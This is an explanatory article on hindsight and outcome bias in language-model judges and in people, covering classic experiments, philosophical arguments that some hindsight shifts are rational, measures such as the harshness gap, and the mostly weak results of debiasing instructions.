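# Do language model judges show hindsight bias, and can prompting remove it?

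## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and how each is measured

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning what happened, to judge that it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. Psychologists have measured it in people since the 1970s. It is now a concern for language models too, because companies and researchers ask them to grade reasoning after the results are in. In an invented example, an investment firm asks a model to score a memo from 0 to 10 for the quality of its reasoning. The memo recommends buying a stake in a small shipping company and puts the chance of losing the money at one in five. The model gives it 7. The firm then submits the same memo in a fresh conversation, with a sentence added at the end saying that the firm bought the stake and lost everything it put in, and the model gives it 5.5.

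The memo and the facts available to its author are the same both times, so unless the 1.5-point drop is noise, the result caused it. Do real models mark down sound reasoning in this way, and does a sentence in the prompt telling them to disregard the result restore the score?

A model judge is a language model used to grade or compare reasoning, answers or decisions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that make forecasts, uses one for two typical tasks: deciding whether a forecast such as "the FBI" matches the official answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and rating how the forecaster's written reasoning treated a given piece of evidence. Simple text matching is unreliable for the first task and cannot do the second.

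Model judges have well-documented weaknesses. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of two candidate answers and found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a catalogue of such biases that includes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks broken steps when the final answer is correct. This is the reverse of the memo case, because a good result makes bad reasoning look better.

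Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result when the judge has all the information the decision-maker had. It differs from hindsight bias, which distorts the judge's estimate of the odds. After reading that the shipping money was lost, a judge with hindsight bias puts the original risk at 40% and marks the memo down for saying 20%, while a judge with outcome bias can accept the 20% and still call the decision poor. Both biases lower the grade, so it is impossible to tell from the grade alone which one caused it.

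### Fischhoff's 1975 experiment

The standard experiment on hindsight bias dates from 1975 and is described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and asked for the probability of each of four possible outcomes. The passages covered a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two patients in psychotherapy. He randomly assigned the students to five groups. The Before group read only the passage, while each of the four After groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as what had really happened. That sentence was false for three of the four After groups, so any shift towards the reported outcome could not simply reflect the students' knowledge of history.

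Among the English-speaking students who read about the Gurkhas, the Before group put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while the group told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The Before group gave a Gurkha victory, which never happened, a 21.3% chance, and the students told that it had happened gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff ran six versions with four outcomes each, and in all 24 comparisons, readers who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than the Before group did. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Readers also weighed the evidence differently depending on the outcome they were told. In a Hebrew version, they rated on a seven-point scale how relevant it was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who thought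 the Gurkhas had won.

Nobody asked the After groups in this first experiment to set the outcome aside, and they may have learned something real about colonial wars from hearing who won one. Fischhoff's second experiment addressed much of this objection by asking 80 new students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their answers still put the reported outcome an average of 9.2 points above the Before figure. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the excess was 8.7 points. Fischhoff's data do not show whether the students failed to notice the outcome's effect on their view of the case or noticed it and could not undo it.

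Replications disagree on the size of the effect with passages like these, so there is no single agreed human figure to compare a model with. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the original paper's second experiment with 890 people and found a mean effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all the comparisons gave d = 0.12. The second failure, by Pinto (2024), reports its main result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues and may use the same data.

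### Baron and Hershey's five studies

Model judges usually give grades and seldom give probabilities. The closest human counterpart to their work is Baron and Hershey's (1988) *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, in which people rated the quality of the thinking behind a decision after reading how it had turned out. Baron and Hershey distinguished information held by the decider alone, by the judge alone, and by both. When the decider knew things that the judge does not, a bad result can be fair evidence about those things. To rule this out, they wrote cases in which the decider had no private information. The text gives every probability, and the judge knows only what the decider knew plus the result.

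In the first case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty undergraduates rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings averaged 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death.

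The table gives the results of all five studies. Percentages express the difference as a share of the whole scale.

| Study | Judges | What they rated | Rating after good result minus rating after bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 students | Medical decisions, −3 to 3 | 0.70 (12%) |
| 2 | 41 students | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97, depending on the type of case (6–8%) |
| 3 | 40 students | Gambles for money, −30 to 30 | 9.91 (17%) |
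| 4 | 29 students | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 2.90 (5%) |
| 4 | 25 of the same students | Physician's future competence, 0 to 100 | 3.41 (3%) |
| 5 | 111 students | Willingness to let another student choose for them | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

The gambles in Study 3 are the cleanest test because the students were told to assume a fair roulette wheel and a decider who knew no more than they did, which rules out skill and inside knowledge. In one gamble, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. The outcome of a rejected gamble also mattered, as students rated the decision to refuse 5.03 points higher if the gamble would have lost.

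Study 4 removed another possible reason to judge the decision by its result. The physician who made the decision did not perform the procedure, so a death was not evidence about surgical skill. The analysis included only ratings from students who agreed that the result should not count. Study 5 showed each student only one result, so students could not compare versions of the same choice with good and bad results.

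Agreeing that results are irrelevant did little to prevent outcome bias. In Study 1, the experimenters asked the last eight students whether they ought to take the result into account, and seven said no. Four of the eight said they had not taken it into account, but all four had, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw a single version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large effect (d = 1.10). The effect was also large when the patient made the choice himself (d = 0.77). Unlike the original students, most of the online participants thought the result should count, so for many of them the lower rating followed from a principle they openly held. Only 44 leaned the other way, and among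 them d was still 0.64. Researchers can easily run the same check on a model judge by asking it, in a separate conversation, whether results should count.

Baron and Hershey described two ways that knowing the result of a decision can lead to a harsher rating of it. In the first, knowing the result raises the judged probability of the bad outcome (hindsight bias), so the decision seems riskier and gets a lower rating. In the second, knowing the result lowers the rating directly, without changing the judged probability. Attention may play a part in the second, since a death during surgery makes the risk of death stand out as an argument against operating. In Study 2, they found that pattern for surgery that a physician chose, but not for surgery that the patient chose or for decisions about tests, and they could not explain why.

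Their studies block the first route by stating the odds, so the differences in the table should come from the second. They concede that a judge may privately doubt the stated odds. The shipping memo gives odds of "one in five" to block the first route for a model in the same way. Most of what model judges read contains no odds, so a lower grade may have come by either route. Asking the judge for a probability as well as a grade helps to tell the two apart.

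### The harshness gap and the remaining share

An experiment on a model judge needs at least two versions of the same task. In the foresight condition the judge does not know the result. In the hindsight condition the judge learns the result before grading. The harshness gap is the mean score in foresight minus the mean score after a bad result, for identical text:

harshness gap = F − B

Baron and Hershey instead subtracted the score after a bad result from the score after a good one. A difference shows that results affect the judge's scores, but not that bad results make the judge harsher, because the whole difference could come from generosity after good results. The following figures for the shipping memo are invented.

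| Version of the memo (invented figures) | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No result (F) | 7.0 |
| The firm lost the money (B) | 5.5 |
| The firm doubled its money (G) | 7.4 |
| The firm lost the money, and the prompt tells the judge to ignore this (B′) | 6.4 |

The good-minus-bad difference is 7.4 − 5.5 = 1.9. The harshness gap is 7.0 − 5.5 = 1.5, and the other 0.4 is a bonus for success. A second judge that scored the memo 7.0 with no result, 7.0 after a loss and 8.9 after a gain would have the same good-minus-bad difference but a harshness gap of zero. An analyst whose investment failed would have reason to complain only about the first judge, which lowered the score because of the loss.

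As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither their experiment nor the one they repeated had a version without a result, so nobody can compute a harshness gap from either. Study 5 comes closest, because its students stated their willingness to let another student decide before they knew anything about that student, and again after reading about two wins or two losses. Of the 56 who read about wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; of the 55 who read about losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less. The two shifts look about equally strong, but the students learned of the other person's choices and results together, so the shifts do not isolate the effect of the results.

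The remaining share expresses how much of the harshness gap is left after a remedy:

remaining share = (F − B′) / (F − B)

A remaining share of 1 means that the remedy did nothing, and 0 means that it removed the effect. In the invented table, the remedy is an ignore instruction, a sentence telling the judge to set the known result aside. It leaves a gap of 7.0 − 6.4 = 0.6, so the remaining share is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If the instruction had raised the score to 7.3, the share would be −0.3 / 1.5 = −0.2. This would be overcorrection, because the judge would score the memo higher than it does without the result. Blinding withholds the result from the judge, so the share is 0 by construction, provided the judge has no other access to the result.

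The same calculation works for probabilities. Fischhoff's students overshot by 10.8 points without an ignore instruction and by 9.2 points with one, so the remaining share is about 0.85. The two figures come from different students, and the difference between the figures was not statistically significant, so the true share could well be 1.

The share of the gap that a remedy removes is unreliable when the original gap is small, because it is then a ratio of two noisy numbers and can take almost any value. It can also mislead when a remedy raises every grade. Suppose a prompt that has the judge give reasons why another result could have happened (considering the opposite) raises the score after a loss from 5.5 to 6.4, but would also raise the foresight score from 7.0 to 7.9. The gap seems to shrink from 1.5 to 0.6 if the experiment uses the old foresight score, but it is still 1.5 when both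 scores come from the new prompt. Where an instruction makes sense without a result, the experiment should therefore include it in both conditions.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can give the same model both versions of a case in separate conversations with no shared memory, and repeat each as often as the budget allows. Many of the students Baron and Hershey first tested remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which shrank the effect, and later designs had to compare different people.

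### Where model judges already have the result

Reviews of failed agent runs are an obvious place to look for hindsight bias. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often alongside other agents, and after a failure developers want to know which step caused it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes two ways to have a judge find that step. The judge can read the whole run at once, including the ending, or go through it step by step, seeing only what has happened so far. Even with the second method, the judge knows there was a decisive error because it has been asked to find one.

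*ReCast* (2026) applied the whole-run approach to 1,496 failed runs, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs, two of the three agreed in another 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. Agreement among the judges does not rule out hindsight bias, because all three knew the run had failed when they looked for the cause. *CoLFA* (2026) builds something like a remedy into the task by requiring its judge, which receives information about the outcome, to assess each action against what was available at that step.

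Forecasting is a second source of known results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used models to score the written rationales behind more than 55,000 forecasts for sixty patterns of reasoning, then compared the scores with the forecasts' accuracy. The forecasts came from a tournament that researchers were already publishing on in 2014, so a present-day model may have seen many of the outcomes in training, even if the prompt omits them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared a model judge's ratings of forecasters' reasoning with human ratings on 170 events and found an average difference of 0.42 on a five-point scale. The human raters could not see which model had written the reasoning or how the judge had scored it, but neither precaution would keep them from knowing how the event turned out.

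Medical records often contain both a decision and its result. For example, a model that reviews Monday's diagnosis using the complete chart also has Friday's test results. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a 2026 study, *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, on how exposure to future data affects a model's judgement.

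## When a bad result is fair evidence of bad reasoning

A harsher grade after a bad result can be justified. Careful reasoning succeeds more often than careless reasoning, so a failure is some evidence of carelessness, and a judge who knows little else should use it. The extra harshness is bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the failure justifies.

### How far a failure should lower a grade

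Suppose that 80% of the analysts at an investment firm are careful and the rest are careless. Careful analysts' recommendations succeed 70% of the time, and careless analysts' recommendations succeed 40% of the time. A judge has to rate one analyst without reading the analyst's memo, and learns only that the recommendation failed. If 100 analysts make one recommendation each, we expect 24 failures from the 80 careful analysts and 12 from the 20 careless ones. Careful analysts therefore account for 24 of the 36 failures, so the judge should lower its estimate of the chance that this analyst was careful from 80% to 67%. A success should raise the estimate to 87.5%, because careful analysts account for 56 of the 64 successes.

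Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, reaches the same answer through odds. The odds that the analyst was careful start at 4 to 1. Careful analysts fail half as often as careless ones (30% against 60%), and this ratio, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds:

4/1 × 30/60 = 2/1, or 67%

If careful work deserves 8 out of 10 and careless work deserves 3, the judge's best estimate of the score is 7.0 with no result, 6.3 after a failure and 7.4 after a success. This judge has a harshness gap of 0.7 even though it is unbiased. An instruction to ignore the result would make its scores less accurate if it closed that gap, so a remaining share of 0 is the right target only where the justified gap is zero.

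If the judge can read the memo and everything the analyst had to go on, and this shows for certain that the analyst was careful, the chance that the analyst was careful starts at 100% instead of 80%. A failure should leave that chance at 100% and the score at 8, because 30 of every 100 careful analysts fail anyway. Any drop in the score is then bias. If the memo leaves a little doubt and the judge starts at 95%, a failure should lower the chance to about 90% and the score by about 0.2. The result should matter less as the judge sees more of the reasoning and the odds.

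A fair judge that lowers its scores after failures must also raise them after successes. In the example, 36% of recommendations fail and 64% succeed, so the scores of 6.3 and 7.4 have a weighted average of 7.0, the same as the score given with no result. A judge that marks down after failures but never marks up after successes cannot be using results purely as evidence, however little of the reasoning it has seen. Comparing the weighted average with the no-result score catches only lopsided judges, because a judge that overreacts equally to failures and successes will still pass.

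### When the decider knew more than the judge

Courts face this problem whenever they review a decision that went wrong. In the American case Sherrod v. Berry, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search turned up no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that the search result was irrelevant, because the jury should not know more than the officer knew when he fired. The dissenters thought the result could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

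In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that courts should use results of this kind more often. She considers a result relevant when it is more probable under one side's version of the facts than under the other's. In her example, half of 200 decisions are good and half are bad. Three-quarters of the good decisions turn out well and three-quarters of the bad ones turn out badly, so a bad result raises the chance that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%.

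She defends using results only as evidence of the facts, including how large the risk was. Once a jury knows the facts, it still has to decide whether taking that risk was acceptable, and the result doesn't help with that. She imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6% whether he wins or loses, so the result is not evidence of whether he was prudent. Similarly, a patient's death can't show whether a doctor should have chosen a $50,000 treatment with a 15% chance of saving a life over a $1,000,000 treatment with a 25% chance. That depends on how much the extra ten percentage points are worth.

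The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and defends hindsight bias itself. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, discusses a therapist who does not report a patient's violent thoughts. People who learn that the patient later injured someone think that the therapist's evidence pointed more strongly to violence. Hedden's argument that they may be right runs as follows:

1. The judge rarely has all the decider's evidence. The therapist met the patient and noticed things that a short case summary cannot convey.
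2. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.
3. The patient's violence therefore makes it more likely that the evidence missing from the summary also pointed to violence.
4. So the judge should raise the estimate of how strongly the therapist's whole evidence pointed that way.

The second premise is hard to reject without rejecting evidence altogether, though it can fail in unusual cases, such as when someone has planted misleading clues. Whether the first holds depends on the experiment. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, states it as two conditions, that the decider may have been able to know the risk and that they may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they learned. Like a court with a reluctant witness, a model judge that reads a two-line answer without the work behind it doesn't see everything the decider had to go on.

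### When the judge has the same evidence

Hedden has another argument for cases in which the judge holds every piece of the decider's evidence. It rests on the difference between having evidence and knowing what it supports:

1. A judge can have all the evidence and still be unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion.
2. Learning that the evidence strongly supports a conclusion should make the judge more confident that the conclusion is true.
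3. Support of this kind runs both ways. If A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable.
4. So learning that the conclusion is true should make the judge more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

He gives the example of someone who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember how to write one step of the statistical formula. One version of the formula puts the chance of cancer after exposure at 0.999, and the other puts it at 0.001. The person thinks each version is equally likely to be right. If an exposed patient then develops the cancer, the chance that the first version is right rises from 50% to 99.9%, although the raw data have not changed.

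Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, reaches the same conclusion by treating claims about what it is rational to expect as hypotheses that make predictions. For example, a basketball fan has studied all the reports and thinks they favour a star player staying in Cleveland, but the player leaves for Miami. He would have been more likely to stay if the reports really had favoured Cleveland, so his leaving counts somewhat against the fan's reading of them. Bronfman compares this with consulting a lawyer who has read the same documents as the client. The client should be more confident in a legal claim if the lawyer is confident of it, and should defer to perfect reasoning about those documents at least as much as to the lawyer.

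Hedden takes seriously, but rejects, the objection that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supports and so would have nothing to learn from the result. One reason is a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed logical errors in 99% of people. She ought to doubt her proof, even though it is correct. Hedden adds that even if the objection succeeded, it would matter little for real judges, who are not perfect reasoners and have to allow for their own mistakes.

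His argument supports a shift toward the known result, but it does not establish how large the shift should be, and he accepts that people may shift too far. The argument also applies only when the judge is uncertain about the odds. A judge who knows that a roulette wheel is fair has no such uncertainty, and one who trusts a memo's stated risk of one in five has very little. When the material gives no odds, some shift may be reasonable even though the judge has every document the decider had.

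### Remembering one's own forecast

The cases so far concern other people's decisions. Sanchirico regards the same shift as plainly irrational when people judge their own past beliefs, because someone who is asked what they would have thought without the result should not use the result to answer. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), he assumes that people are unsure exactly how confident they were, and that they trust their own judgement enough to think their confidence tended to be higher for things that turned out true. If both are true, then after an event happens, anyone who updates by Bayes' rule must raise their estimate of how likely they had thought it was.

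Dorst first makes the point about someone else. A stranger might guess that Dorst's brother puts the chance that Dorst likes broccoli at 60%. After learning that Dorst does like it, the stranger should raise that guess, since the brother probably knew. Dorst says that a person's own past opinion is no different if they cannot read it off exactly. In symbols, let e be the event, P(e) the person's earlier probability for it, and E an average over the values that P(e) might have had. Then:

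E(P(e) given e) − E(P(e)) = Cov(P(e), e) / probability of e

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the earlier probabilities are higher on average in cases where the event happens. The shift is positive exactly when the covariance is positive.

How much a forecaster can justifiably revise her estimate of her earlier opinion depends on how unsure she is of it. Suppose she cannot tell whether she had thought 60% or 80%, considers both equally likely, and trusts that events happen as often as her opinions imply. Her estimate of her earlier opinion is 70%, and it should rise to 71.4% once the event has happened. A large shift, such as the 9.2 points in Fischhoff's second experiment, needs much more uncertainty. With four possible outcomes the average probability is 25%, and a student unsure whether she would have thought 10% or 40% could justify a rise of 9 points. It would not be absurd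 for a student to be that unsure after reading a short passage about an unfamiliar war.

Commenters on *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* objected that a forecaster who gave an honest number has no hidden "real" opinion left to estimate. One compared the hindsight shift to seeing the answers after an exam and claiming to have known them. Another pointed out that the shift makes forecasters' records look better than they were. Dorst replied that the number someone states is only an estimate of what they think, and can be wrong.

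The objectors are right about any forecast on record, because the result cannot change the number the forecaster gave. Dorst himself says the shift is irrational for someone who is certain of their earlier judgement, for example because the objective odds were clear. His argument therefore hardly applies to a model judge grading a memo that states the probability. It could apply to a model that must guess what it would have said without the result, since a fresh conversation contains no earlier answer to look up.

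### Do the experiments still show a bias?

Hedden's argument implies that psychologists may have spent decades calling sensible reasoning a bias, but Gerken (2024) replies in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* that they knew about the problem. He restates Hedden's main points as two principles and argues that researchers often recognise them, use them to explain their findings and design studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey guarded against the problem by stating the odds in their cases. Legal scholars were less careful, at least up to 2003. Sanchirico searched the large literature applying hindsight bias to law and found only two mentions of the legitimate use of results, both in footnotes.

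The psychologists Hershey and Baron complained in 1992 that research on judging by results had failed to establish a bias. In *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), Lipshitz answered that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of a known fallacy, which is to infer "a bad result means a bad decision" from "bad decisions lead to bad results". The worked example shows that the probabilistic version can be sound if the conclusion is modest. In that example, the analyst was still probably careful, even after the failure. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study the effect without deciding whether it is a bias, which is reasonable because a harshness gap is worth measuring either way.

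Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tested whether the effect is a bias. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, they compared people who saw one ending of a story with people who saw both a harmful ending and a neutral one. If people believed that the ending should change their view of the risk, it should do so in both designs. The effect was much weaker when people saw both endings, so people seem to reject most of it on reflection. Judgements of deserved punishment were an exception, and Kneer and Skoczeń do not call that effect a bias. Their method is persuasive but not decisive, because people who see both endings may simply want to look consistent. The results are also weaker evidence about people who openly think results should count, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants did.

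### Three questions to ask of an experiment

In records of real decisions, bad reasoning is more common among failures, so a judge who grades failures lower may be right. If an experimenter instead attaches good and bad results to the same text at random, the result carries no information about the text's quality, and a lower grade after failure is inaccurate. That grade may still be a sensible inference from a misleading report if the judge doesn't know the results were assigned at random.

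If the judge has all the decider's information, including the odds, any gap between its ratings of the same decision after good and bad outcomes is bias. If the judge lacks some of that information, the outcome can justify some adjustment, and only the part of the gap beyond that adjustment is bias. The experimenter then has to estimate the justified adjustment or remove the need for it by giving the judge the missing information.

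Whether a bad result is fair evidence depends on whether the question is about the world or about someone's reasoning. If a toaster explodes, that is good evidence that it was dangerous, and a judge asked how dangerous it was should use the explosion. The explosion is much weaker evidence about whether an engineer read the test reports sensibly. Kneer and Skoczeń asked separately how likely the harm was "from an objective point of view" and whether the person had good reasons to expect none. Questions about blame or responsibility are harder to interpret because, as Baron and Hershey point out, people may take them to be about how much punishment is appropriate.

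| Experiment or task | Result set by chance? | Same information, with odds? | Question about | Is a gap a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff's first experiment | Yes | Same passage, no odds | The world | Not necessarily |
| Baron and Hershey's gambles | Yes, in effect: the same choice appears with both results | Yes | The reasoning | Yes |
| Finding the step that sank a failed agent run | No | Varies | The world | Not necessarily |
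| Grading each step of that run as a decision | No | Varies | The reasoning | Only the part beyond the justified adjustment |

The two agent tasks use the same log, and developers can easily confuse them. A judge needs information about a crash to find the step that caused it. If the same judge then grades that step as careless, that information may have lowered the grade of a choice that was sensible when the agent made it.

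## What has reduced hindsight bias in people: warnings, incentives and considering the opposite

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to reduce hindsight bias in people by warning them about it, rewarding accuracy, or having them work out how things could have gone differently. Their results are the natural baseline for prompts that try the same methods on a language model. Most of these experiments measured probabilities and few measured grades, so they are more relevant to hindsight bias than to outcome bias.

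### Why the bias is hard to undo

Roese and Vohs (2012), in their review *Hindsight Bias*, divide hindsight bias into three errors. People misremember what they predicted, they come to think that the result was bound to happen, or they think that they personally could have foreseen it. Only the first error requires an earlier prediction. Jurors haven't made one, and neither has a model judge reading a memo for the first time, so they can make only the other two errors.

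Roese and Vohs trace these errors to several causes. When people learn a result, facts that fit it become easier to recall than facts that don't. In one experiment they describe, people told that a company's stock had risen or fallen had more thoughts that matched the result they heard. People also link the facts into a causal story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the ending seems. If the result is easy to explain, they mistakenly conclude that it was likely all along. Motives matter too, because people want the world to be predictable and want to think well of themselves. For example, someone responsible for a failure may insist that nobody could have seen it coming, while a bystander may claim to have known.

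These causes need different remedies. If people exaggerate what they knew to look good, paying them to be accurate should help. But if knowing the result has changed what comes to mind, they may already be trying hard to be accurate and failing. They would then need something that reminds them of the reasons to expect a different result.

### Warnings and instructions

*The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976; journal version 1977) tested two kinds of warning on 109 volunteers in Oregon. The volunteers saw 27 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers and the correct one circled. They had to give the probability they would have assigned to one of the answers if they had not known which was right. One question asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. In an earlier experiment in the same work, people who did not know the answer gave "Chinese",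 which is correct, an average probability of 13%, while people who knew it thought they would have said 32%.

All the volunteers received this ignore instruction, and 39 received nothing else. Another 34 also read that their answers were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could. The remaining 36 read an explanation of the bias with a worked example. They were asked to do everything possible to avoid the bias, advised to think about how the wrong answer might have fitted with what they knew, and warned not to overcorrect.

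The table shows the averages. The remaining shares compare each warning with the ignore instruction alone.

| Group | Correct answers: probability | Correct answers: remaining share | Wrong answers: probability | Wrong answers: remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the answers | 52.6% | | 47.9% | |
| Knew them, ignore instruction only | 62.2% | 1 | 39.6% | 1 |
| Also urged to work hard | 61.8% | 0.96 | 40.7% | 0.87 |
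| Also told about the bias | 63.1% | 1.09 | 40.3% | 0.92 |

Neither warning made a noticeable difference. The comparison is a little rough, because the foresight figures come from 68 people in the earlier experiment and the volunteers joined whichever group's session suited them. Still, the three groups that knew the answers gave almost identical estimates.

Fischhoff's explanation for hindsight bias was that people fit a new fact into everything else they know as soon as they hear it, without noticing, and can't easily undo this. His best advice was to ask, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", though he admitted that he had no evidence that this worked. He had already recommended something similar when explaining the bias to participants, without success, but he hadn't required them to write down a reason for the wrong answer or show that they had looked for one.

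Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite two other experiments, both from 1978, in which warning people about the bias also failed. They then tested their own instruction in a mock trial. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour tape, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator on the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood that the operator could have prevented would do $1,000,000 of damage. So the operator was worth the money only if the chance of such a flood was above 10% a year.

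In the foresight condition, students acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight condition, students acted as jurors after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both conditions. Six of the 25 committee members (24%) wanted the operator, but 15 of the 26 jurors (57.7%) held the city liable for not having one.

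Another 25 jurors heard the trial with extra instructions from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which the event might have happened differently or not at all. The defence lawyer also invited them to imagine that there had been no flood. Fourteen of the 25 (56.0%) still found the city liable. The share of the bias that remained is (56.0 − 24) / (57.7 − 24), or about 0.95.

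That figure measures only what the extra wording added to an ordinary instruction to ignore the outcome. In both trial versions, the judge had already told jurors to assess the risk from the information available when the city made its decision, and more than half still found the city liable. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between the two sets of jurors has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 27 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit. The change from a committee meeting to a trial may also have affected the verdicts, since trials invite people to assign blame, although the jurors also gave higher probabilities of a flood.

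Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that jurors may have missed the instruction during a long trial, or heard it but never imagined another outcome. In the experiments where considering the opposite had worked, participants had to state their reasons or list supporting facts.

Other wordings have had mixed results. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes a 2006 patent experiment by Mandel in which telling mock jurors to avoid hindsight did not help. It also describes a 2002 experiment by Clarkson and colleagues on jurors' judgements of an auditor. A paragraph that defined hindsight bias and mentioned its occurrence in jurors made no difference, but a longer version reduced the effect. The longer version pointed out that jurors knew things the auditor could not have known, and said that using this knowledge was "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

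The longer version gave jurors a reason why the result should not count. This could matter a great deal to people who think it should, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants did. But someone can accept that reason and become more lenient while still believing that the failure was easy to predict. This kind of instruction may therefore reduce outcome bias more than hindsight bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes a similar split in a mock trial. Jurors instructed to ignore unflattering evidence about a defendant thought him more aggressive than jurors who had never heard it did, but they were no more likely to convict him.

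Conklin thought that most warnings fail because people get them after the outcome has already affected how they see the case. He recruited 132 people online and gave each person one of two short cases. In one, two politicians were killed after a speaker's angry rally, and in the other, a prank gave an elderly man a heart attack. Before reading the case, half the participants read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. They were also told to take in the facts as if they did not know the outcome. These participants put the likelihood that the behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for people who read no warning (p = 0.007).

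Conklin calls the warning highly effective, but everyone in his experiment knew the outcome, so there is no foresight estimate from which to calculate the share of the bias that remained. If people who did not know the outcome would have said 20%, that share is about 0.6. If they would have said 50%, the warning overcorrected, and estimates fell well below 50%. Participants had just read that such estimates are usually too high, so they may simply have lowered theirs.

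His experiment doesn't test the timing either, because no group read the warning after the facts. Fischhoff mentions a study that makes the idea plausible. People who learned of mitigating circumstances before someone provoked them retaliated less, while people who learned of them afterwards retaliated about as much as usual. But Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction didn't help, even though part of it came before any witness spoke. The jurors had already heard about the flood by then.

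### Paying people for accuracy

Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in an article also called *Hindsight Bias*, tested whether a cash prize helps people remember what they originally thought. They asked 59 biology students in Germany 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark banknote. The students saw the correct answers to half the questions straight after giving their estimates and to the other half a week later. They then tried to recall their original estimates. At that point, 28 of them learned that the three with the most accurate recall would each win 25 marks, more than the 18 marks everyone received for taking part.

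The bias score was how far a recalled estimate had moved from the original towards the correct answer, as a percentage of the gap between the original and the correct answer. For example, a student who guessed 15 cm, learned that the note was 15.9 cm long and remembered guessing 15.3 cm would score 33%. A score of 0% means perfect recall.

The prize had no significant effect overall, but it seemed to help where memories were weak. For half the questions, the students had written down a reason with their original estimate. On the questions without reasons, the bias averaged 17% for students who had not heard about the prize and 12% for the two groups together. That implies an average of about 7% for the students competing for the prize, so about 0.4 of the bias remained. On the questions with reasons, the bias averaged 3% and the prize made no difference.

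Writing a reason was therefore the stronger remedy, with a remaining share of 3/12, or 0.25. The students gave reasons for their own estimates before they knew the answer, which is different from considering the opposite. Hell and colleagues think the reasons made the original estimates more memorable, but concede that the students may just have spent longer on those questions.

Both findings concern people who had made an earlier estimate that they could try to recall. Hell and colleagues contrast these findings with a 1987 experiment by Davies, in which people wrote down their thoughts about how some psychology experiments might turn out. Two weeks later they learned the results and said what they would have predicted without knowing them. Their notes did not reduce the bias. A juror is in a worse position, with neither an earlier estimate nor notes.

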